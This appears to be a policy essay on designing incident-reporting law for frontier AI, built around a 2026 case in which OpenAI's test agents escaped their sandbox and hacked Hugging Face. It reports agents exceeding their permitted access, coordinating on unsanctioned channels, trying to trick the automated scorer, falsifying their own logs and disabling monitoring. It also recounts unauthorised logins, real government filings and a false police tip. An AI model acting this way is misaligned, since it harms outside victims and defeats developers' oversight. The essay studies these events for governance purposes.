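There is little direct evidence on whether feedback increases reporting. In a 2006 survey of doctors and nurses at six Australian hospitals, Sue Evans and colleagues found that lack of feedback was the most commonly cited barrier to reporting medical incidents, with about 60% of respondents agreeing that it was one. But the survey relies on what people say about their own reporting, and a company's lawyers may care much less about a reply than a nurse does. The fall in participation in CISA's automated service is consistent with poor information driving organizations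 away, though the auditors mainly blamed weak recruitment. Pilots get a newsletter of lessons from NASA's reporting system, but they also get immunity, so we can't tell how much feedback contributes to their high reporting rate.

CISA could test the idea once CIRCIA takes effect. It could send every reporting company any urgent warnings the company needs, and randomly choose half to also receive an account of similar attacks and of how CISA had used their report. Over the next two years, CISA would compare how many companies in each half voluntarily reported near misses, and how complete their later mandatory reports were. With 7,900 companies in each half, and about one in ten filing a voluntary report, CISA could reliably detect a difference of two percentage points in the voluntary reporting rate.

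A similar test could show whether the warnings themselves work. When CISA has more ransomware tips of equal urgency than its staff can handle at once, it could call the victims in random order and record how many had their data encrypted within 30 days. If encryption was much less common among those called on the first day than among those called on the third, CISA would have a measured benefit to compare with its $9 billion estimate.

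## What do frontier AI laws require, and what did the Hugging Face breach show?

Cyber laws usually require the victim of an attack to report it, but the new AI laws require the developer of the AI model involved to report, even if someone else suffers the harm. California's SB 53, the first such law in the United States, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also handles earthquakes and wildfires.

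### Four kinds of critical safety incident

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, written shortly before it passed, lists the four branches of the definition. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Branch | Key words | Would probably count | Would not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | A gang steals a model and uses it to disable a hospital, and a patient dies | Spies copy a developer's best model, and nobody is hurt |
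| Catastrophic harm | "materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An agent's cyberattack does $2 billion of damage | The same attack does $200 million of damage |
| Loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | An agent ignores its operators at a water plant and injures a worker | An agent escapes its operators but hurts nobody |
| Deception | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | A model in everyday use falsifies its logs to hide preparations for a major cyberattack | A model lies in a test designed to find out whether it will lie |

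Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them can run the model. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.

A catastrophic risk is a danger that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The danger qualifies only if the model would do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

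The deception branch is the only one that doesn't require harm. It applies when a model uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and only in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The threshold is high because legislators raised it. According to the committee, they limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. CISA's proposal under CIRCIA also requires an actual impact, but an outage can qualify.

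### What the developer must send

Under SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The form has to ask for only four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
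- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of a model

CIRCIA's form would include questions about causes, affected systems, defenses and the victim's response. A developer could complete California's form without explaining how the incident happened or naming anyone it harmed. A developer that learns more may send an amended report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

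The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Attorney General or Cal OES may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering risks such as the loss of trade secrets. SB 53's reporting section does not limit how the reports can be used or shield developers from liability, so a developer's lawyers have good reason to include little detail in the "short and plain statement".

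The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the earlier example, where disclosing a theft would cost $3 million, a $1 million fine would not deter concealment even if detection were certain.

Developers get little back from reporting under SB 53, which doesn't require Cal OES to reply to a report or warn other developers. Cal OES must publish an anonymized summary every year, and the first is due on January 1, 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summaries will be hard to anonymize because only a handful of companies train models of this size.

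### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state opened its reporting portal in November 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours would start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If officials apply the law that way, developers will largely control their own deadlines, as listed companies do under the US securities rule. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

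Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. An event outside California's definition is therefore outside the other two as well, so New York's shorter deadline doesn't apply to it.

### The EU's graded deadlines

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but its Code of Practice does. Developers sign the Code voluntarily and can follow it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI and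 Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused.

| What the model led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, possibly because an attack can spread to new victims within days, while it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

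The EU also asks for much more information than California does, including the chain of events, the harm, the developer's response and the root cause. Officials must keep the information confidential, but no rule like CIRCIA's use limit stops the Commission from acting on it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

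### Agents break into Hugging Face

These laws faced their first major test in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion but didn't know who was responsible.

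On July 21, OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its own models had carried out the breach, which it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

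OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.
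- About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- They seemed to want mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal answers.
- They looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications.

The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. But Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

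The researchers had unusually good access, with six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand full records. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. However, OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers agreed not to assess its safeguards, the extent of the security failure or the company's own investigation. They also acknowledged considering the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. A government investigator with legal powers would not face most of these limits.

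### Why the breach "did not meet the threshold"

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena had reached a more cautious conclusion in July, that the law arguably didn't apply. They ruled out three of the four branches because each requires harm that didn't occur. The stolen-weights branch fails because nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and OpenAI has reported no theft of weights. The catastrophic-harm branch fails because the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, although agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight and evade their developer's control. The loss-of-control branch fits what happened fairly well, but it also requires a death or an injury.

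Arnold and Llerena divided the remaining branch, deception, into three elements and found each one uncertain. They wrote a month before the METR report, which affects some of their points.

| Element | Arnold and Llerena's view in July | What later evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Possible, but the agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task | Agents falsified some records, though they rarely seemed to be trying to fool people |
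| Outside a test designed to elicit the behavior | Arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, not deception | Agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The hardest to meet, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured | Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that lasted days |

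SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. The agents cheated during OpenAI's evaluation, but it was designed to test hacking skill, so the exclusion doesn't apply. KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it says that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

The METR findings make the case for the deception branch stronger than it looked in July. An agent that alters its own records interferes with something its developer uses for monitoring, even if it only wants to fool an automated scorer. But the falsifications the researchers saw were small, and the agents were mistaken about how the scorer worked. The main obstacle is still the requirement that catastrophic risk increase. Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly any improvement in a model's abilities could make its actions more dangerous, so it is hard to say when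 a particular event "demonstrates" a material increase. Cal OES's answer is defensible, but the agency gave it 16 days before METR published its report.

The definition also requires a developer to know a great deal before it must report. OpenAI announced its models' role on July 21. Even if it had discovered the incident only that day, a report would have been due by August 5. The METR report, which has the best public evidence on whether the agents were deceptive, came out three weeks after that. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition makes reporting depend on the kind of information that reports are supposed to produce.

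A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a weak defense in this case, because the developer's own models escaped and attacked another company. The general principle is still sensible. An office that watches for catastrophic AI risks doesn't need a report when, for example, a criminal tricks an OpenAI accountant into paying a false invoice.

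State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours when, for example, a model acted autonomously without a user's request. But the incident would also have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have raised much the same objection.

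### When did OpenAI discover it?

SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, which could be dated in several ways. OpenAI's July announcement said its own security team discovered the anomalous activity. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

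These accounts may be compatible, since the security team could have noticed strange activity on its own network without knowing where it led. Mission Local reports that OpenAI also acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before the attack. If that activity was an early part of the same incident, the discovery date could be much earlier. The hospital group's odd log-ins on day 9 were similarly ambiguous, but OpenAI also had to connect its own software to an attack on someone else.

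### Did voluntary disclosure work well enough?

A defender of the current law could argue that the public learned about the breach without the law. OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face's announcement and told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. In late August it published a 37-page technical report with far more detail than California's form requires.

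But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and its investigators were trying to trace it, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence. Other incidents took longer to emerge. Mission Local says Reuters connected OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not previously disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover these events either.

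More cases appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed against five AI companies on November 12. Citing news reports, it alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. No court has tested these allegations.

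Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened after the breach. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard for outsiders to check because the reporting threshold is high and the reports are confidential. If Cal OES's first summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing qualified or developers failed to report incidents that did.

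### California goes to court

Attorneys general from several states had already demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

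The complaint also says OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Its introduction doesn't specify how many of these events had been disclosed, but it alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. On July 28, OpenAI had written publicly that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident, and "a few" more during other tests. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one counts losses of control and the other counts accounts entered. But Bonta's investigation produced a total that California's reporting system had not made public.

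The investigation also had limits. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

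*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, although the court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from them, which could cost far more.

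One detail in the complaint may matter more for SB 53 than the Hugging Face breach. Boone reports that OpenAI said in early October it had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer to the deception branch because the agents were in ordinary internal use, not in a test designed to elicit deception. The branch would still apply only if the agents used deceptive techniques and the episode demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. There appears to be no public record of whether OpenAI reported it to Cal OES.

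### The European Commission's questions

By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report summarized by The Next Web. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the Hugging Face attack much better than any of California's branches. If OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by July 21, a first report would have been due by July 26. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI says one of the models involved was an internal prototype it never intended to release, and Greenblatt estimates that the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world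 conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test stops being internal once the agents attack another company. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI filed a report under the EU rules.

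## Which design lessons carry over to frontier AI?

Lawmakers designed cyber incident reporting for companies that outsiders attack. In the Hugging Face breach, however, the attackers' developer had the most to explain. Cybersecurity and frontier AI differ in at least six ways that matter for reporting.

| Condition | Cyberattacks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reporters | 316,244 covered entities, by CISA's estimate | A handful of developers |
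| Cause | Usually an outside attacker | Often the developer's own model |
| Who suffers | The reporter, and often its customers | Sometimes outsiders with no link to the developer |
| Visibility | Customers, researchers or the attackers may reveal the event | The most capable models may run only inside the company |
| Measurement | Hours of outage, records stolen, money lost | No settled measure of "loss of control" or "deception" |
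| Danger of the report itself | It may describe a weakness, which a patch can usually fix | It may describe a dangerous capability, which is harder to remove |

A lesson from cybersecurity should carry over only if the conditions behind it also hold for AI.

### Which events count?

Reporting rules for cyberattacks seem to work best when they combine numerical thresholds with a clause for serious cases that fall below them. This approach depends on victims being able to measure the damage within days, and on damaging attacks generally being the ones officials need to know about. Neither condition holds well for AI. For example, the Hugging Face breach fell far short of California's harm thresholds, but governments had good reason to want the details.

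Counting damage one incident at a time creates another gap. Gomez and colleagues compared the California and EU rules and found no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). If one model's agents caused 60 separate incidents of $20 million each, the damage would total $1.2 billion, but no single incident would reach California's $1 billion threshold.

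Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or reveal a safety failure, and they would let an agency refine the list by regulation. This aims at the right events, but "unexpected" is a weak test on its own because, after the summer of 2026, any developer could say that it expects its agents to escape occasionally.

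Experience elsewhere suggests that companies will use leeway in reporting rules to withhold information. Wei and Heim describe how, when rules on which defect documents to hand over were unclear, carmakers told US regulators that problems were not safety-related. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for those same problems. Wei and Heim also cite a 2023 study of state breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key, and states that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

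More precise wording won't help if nobody can measure what it describes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that loss of control has no agreed evaluation method, and compares "critical safety incident" with CIRCIA's key term, which was still unsettled four years after the law passed. A better approach is to replace counts of damage with boundaries an investigator can check. For example, whether an agent logged in to someone else's server is usually much less debatable than whether it was "deceptive".

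### Would a broad definition flood the agency?

An agency is less likely to be overwhelmed by reports when few companies file them. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the total that California's Attorney General attributes to OpenAI, the agency would receive 400 reports. If each report took ten hours of expert time, two or three full-time employees could read them all.

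But one developer can run thousands of agents. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in ten evaluation runs. At that rate, five developers that each ran 1,000 similar evaluations a year would together have 9,500 events to report, more than half the incidents CISA expects from all US critical infrastructure.

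The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The EU's cyber rules offer a partial answer, since they group recurring faults that have the same apparent root cause. If 700 agents join one attack, the developer should file one report, even if the same flaw lets them out again the next day.

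### The Frontier Model Forum's case for narrow duties

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out the industry's view in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It argues that mandatory reporting should cover precisely defined events tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and that near misses should be reported through voluntary channels. Broad definitions would bury the important reports, and vague ones would lead companies to report inconsistently. The Forum also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report.

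Much of this is right. The power grid's rule on attempted attacks shows the danger of vague definitions. The point about sharing is also sound, and a law could address it by stating that only the event itself, not a conversation about it, starts the reporting deadline.

The Forum can also point to a working alternative. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and worrying capabilities, and to use it only for safety and security. The Forum says the agreement led to concrete improvements at member companies in its first year, but doesn't describe them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used.

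The events of summer 2026 are strong evidence against the voluntary part of this argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all members of the Forum, disclosed that their systems had entered other organizations without permission. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This suggests the voluntary arrangement had not given companies enough reason to look. The companies may have told one another about some incidents privately, but officials could not count on hearing about those incidents because the Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

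A voluntary system also needs companies to join. The US railroad regulator copied the pilots' reporting system and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, according to Wei and Heim. They doubt that AI developers would be easier to recruit, because developers compete fiercely and have almost no labor unions, which help run some of the aviation programs.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends requiring reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. That goes a little too far if it includes every attempt that a safeguard stops. For cyberattacks, the case for mandatory reporting was strongest for intrusions that succeed but cause no harm. The AI equivalent is a control that fails without hurting anyone. Developers should have to report those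 failures, but reporting blocked attempts can stay voluntary.

Like a duty to report cyberattacks, this duty would give companies a reason to look less carefully for incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report, and no minimum standard applies to the assessment, a company gains by skipping it. AI developers would therefore need minimum monitoring rules, like the power grid's logging requirement.

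### A sample definition

In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published a useful starting point, the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition applies whether or not the actions affect an outsider. But "significant" is vague, and the definition leaves out actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

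A mandatory definition could use more specific tests. For example, a developer would have to report when it reasonably believes that any of these has happened in training, testing, internal use or public use:

1. One of its models entered a computer system, account or device without the owner's permission.
2. One of its models disabled, evaded or falsified the monitoring or controls that the developer relies on, except in a sealed test designed to provoke that behavior.
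3. A person or a model copied model weights to a place the developer had not approved.
4. One of its models contributed to a death, a serious injury or more than $10 million of damage.
5. A safeguard failed in some other way that a reasonable developer would consider serious.

Only the fourth test requires harm. Events with the same cause within 30 days would count as one incident. The table applies this draft to three events from 2026.

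| Event | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Caught | They entered its systems without permission, so nobody has to decide whether they were deceptive |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications on a live government website | Doubtful | Anyone may use the site, so only the fifth test might apply |
| University of Toronto researchers show that public models can power a worm that adapts as it spreads | Missed | The researchers ran the models themselves, without a frontier developer |

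*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa case. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

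A sixth test could cover cases where a model sends a filing or message to a government body or an emergency service without being instructed to. It would also cover the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police. Extending the test to messages sent to any outsider would cover every misdirected email, which seems too broad.

The draft is also too broad in one respect. Criminals use public models to help them hack, and each successful break-in might satisfy the first test. Developers could instead report customers' misuse as a quarterly total, except for cases that met the test for harm. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic and aggregated reports for a similar purpose.

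The worm is harder to cover because a company that has released a model's weights can't see what other people do with them. If a criminal released such a worm, its victims might have to report under CIRCIA, so cyber law would fill part of the gap. That is a reason to link the two reporting systems rather than broaden the definition of an AI incident.

### Deadlines

Staged reporting is probably the lesson from cybersecurity that carries over best. It helps when the first facts about an incident are useful but incomplete, which is at least as true in AI as in cybersecurity. For example, OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach about five weeks before outside researchers published an explanation of the agents' behavior.

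Groups that disagree about other things can accept phased reporting, which starts with a short notice. Wei and Heim consider phased reports appropriate for severe AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena would allow a simple notice when a full report would interfere with stopping the problem. The Forum objects to deadlines based on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause, but a company could send a short first notice without knowing the cause.

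A deadline of 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred seems workable for most events. The deadline should be 24 hours if agents are still active outside the company or someone is in danger. The developer should also warn the affected outsider immediately, even if its report to the government isn't finished. A hacked company rarely knows who else is under attack, but an AI developer's logs may show whose systems its agents entered.

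A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped much in the Philadelphia case. According to Hoefer, the model sent the false tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, as it does with cyberattacks.

### What the report should contain

Cyber incident forms work best when they ask a few questions that victims can answer, in terms that everyone uses the same way. Most AI developers have not adopted a common equivalent of cybersecurity's ATT&CK catalog. Sidhu and colleagues found inconsistent definitions, categories and monitoring across the field, and they propose a common reporting template. They worry more about competing definitions than competing categories, because the definition of an incident determines who must report, whereas one system can sort incidents by cause and another by harm.

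Developers have an advantage over most hacked companies, because they can record everything an agent does. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent needs. Their list includes the tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, how much autonomy it had, and its messages to other agents. The researchers studied agents that outsiders attack, but they suggest that much the same description could be used when the agent causes the incident.

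These records are useful only if the developer keeps them. The EU's AI Act requires logs for certain systems to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short when an attacker gradually corrupts an agent's memory. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. The records also need protection from the agents, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own.

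The first notice should contain only the date, the boundary crossed, the outsiders affected, and whether the agents are still active. The second report could answer the questions that Arnold and Llerena found missing after the Hugging Face breach:

- How hard was it to escape the test environment?
- Did the instructions or incentives push the agents toward the behavior?
- How did the models and their safeguards differ from the public versions?
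- How long did detection take, and were there earlier warnings?

Some details should stay out of both reports. If a prompt makes a model design a dangerous virus, the agency needs to know that the safeguard failed but doesn't need the prompt in its database. The developer could keep the prompt for cleared investigators to inspect.

### Who else should report?

Cyber law increasingly requires both suppliers and their customers to report, because each holds different evidence. Evidence about AI incidents is also divided. A developer has the model's records, the business that builds a product on the model knows how it set the product up, and an injured outsider may be the first to notice the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

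People tend to report problems to the company that sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If a hospital's AI assistant starts altering prescriptions, the hospital will probably call the software company that sold the assistant, not the developer of the underlying model. That software company should have to pass serious cases on to the developer, which could then check whether other customers have the same problem.

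Matias and Zhang argue that reporting limited to frontier developers misses a large part of the risk, because hundreds of thousands of agent tools are already in circulation. The gap is real, but requiring full reporting from every maker of an agent tool would bring back the cost and volume problems that come with having many reporters. A duty to warn the developer, plus a public channel like California's, seems enough to begin with. US guidance has not yet settled how to divide responsibility either. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed coordination among developers, deployers and users as future work.

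### Secrecy with only a few reporters

Cyber agencies can keep individual reports confidential and publish anonymous totals because thousands of companies report. With only five developers reporting, totals would do little to conceal individual incidents. If an annual summary mentioned one attack by agents on a company that hosts AI models, readers would know which attack it was. Totals would also leave outsiders affected by an incident uninformed, and they may never learn who caused it.

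A short public notice would work better. The agency could publish the developer's name, the date and the kind of boundary crossed once outsiders at risk have had time to protect themselves. The technical details should stay confidential. The case for confidentiality is stronger than in cybersecurity, because a company can patch a server in days but may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from a model.

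The reports still have to reach people who can use them. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report does little good if it stays with a state agency that has limited authority, and they criticize state laws that restrict sharing companies' assessments of internal models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending New York's confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

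This would be quick, since it needs no new law or software. But even with a secure channel, the agencies receiving the reports would need experts to interpret them, and each extra copy gives attackers another target. If ten agencies hold the reports and each has a 2% chance of a breach every year, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 18%. New York could send the short notices to every state and the full reports only to agencies with qualified staff and a reason to act.

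A federal system might make some of this unnecessary. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force put a senior defense official in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials, according to Hoefer. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois let developers satisfy certain state duties by meeting a substantially equivalent federal standard. A developer could then file once, as long as the states still received a copy.

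### Should the law protect a developer that caused the harm?

CIRCIA's protections rest partly on sympathy for the victim. A hospital that criminals have attacked needs help, and punishing it for a frank report seems unfair. That reasoning is much weaker when the report comes from an AI developer whose own agents attacked the hospital. Suppose the attack caused $10 million of damage, and using the developer's report in court would raise the hospital's chance of winning compensation from 50% to 80%. Keeping the report out of court would then cost the hospital $3 million on average, to the developer's benefit.

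The practical argument for protecting reports remains. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which may state what engineers knew and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI proposes testing legal protection for early, candid reports in a pilot program, and IAPS's earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also favored safe harbors. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though doctors' stated intentions are only modest evidence of how AI companies would act.

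The law could treat a report differently depending on whether the failure harmed outsiders. If a control fails and no outsider is harmed, the report could have protections like CIRCIA's, because the main aim is to learn from the failure. If outsiders are harmed, the first notice should not count as an admission of fault, but the people harmed should be able to use the full report in court. A developer would then know that reporting a failure early, before anyone was hurt, was also the safest legal course.

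### Penalties when nobody else can see

A fine deters a company from hiding an incident only if someone is likely to discover it. After a cyberattack, stolen files may appear online. A model that disables its monitoring inside a developer's offices leaves no such trace outside, so the chance of discovery may be very low.

Suppose that reporting such an event would delay a product and cost the developer $50 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make reporting cheaper. With a 50% chance, a fine above $100 million would be enough.

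Inspections are more practical for frontier AI because there are few developers. A government could not regularly inspect more than 300,000 companies, but it could inspect five, compare their logs with their reports and interview staff. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, describes a compatible approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check it. The report acknowledges that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Inspections would be a direct way to do that.

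GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. If victims such as Hugging Face could identify the developer themselves, it would be much riskier for the developer to hide its agent's attack.

### What the agency can give back

Fast, specific warnings are the most useful thing cyber agencies offer, and they depend on the agency knowing something the recipient doesn't. An AI agency will usually know less about a model than its developer does, but it may be the only body that receives reports from all the developers. If two developers report that agents escaped through the same test software, the agency could warn the others the same day.

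Trend statistics, another benefit of cyber reporting, would be much less useful for AI, because a few serious incidents a year can't show which safeguards work. The agency would learn more by investigating each incident thoroughly, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does with plane crashes. The board can't regulate airlines, and Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate. GovAI wants independent investigations of the most serious AI incidents and near misses, followed by checks that the developer has fixed the problem and shared the lessons. It notes that OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

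### Verdicts

| Design choice | Cyber lesson | Condition behind it | Verdict for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
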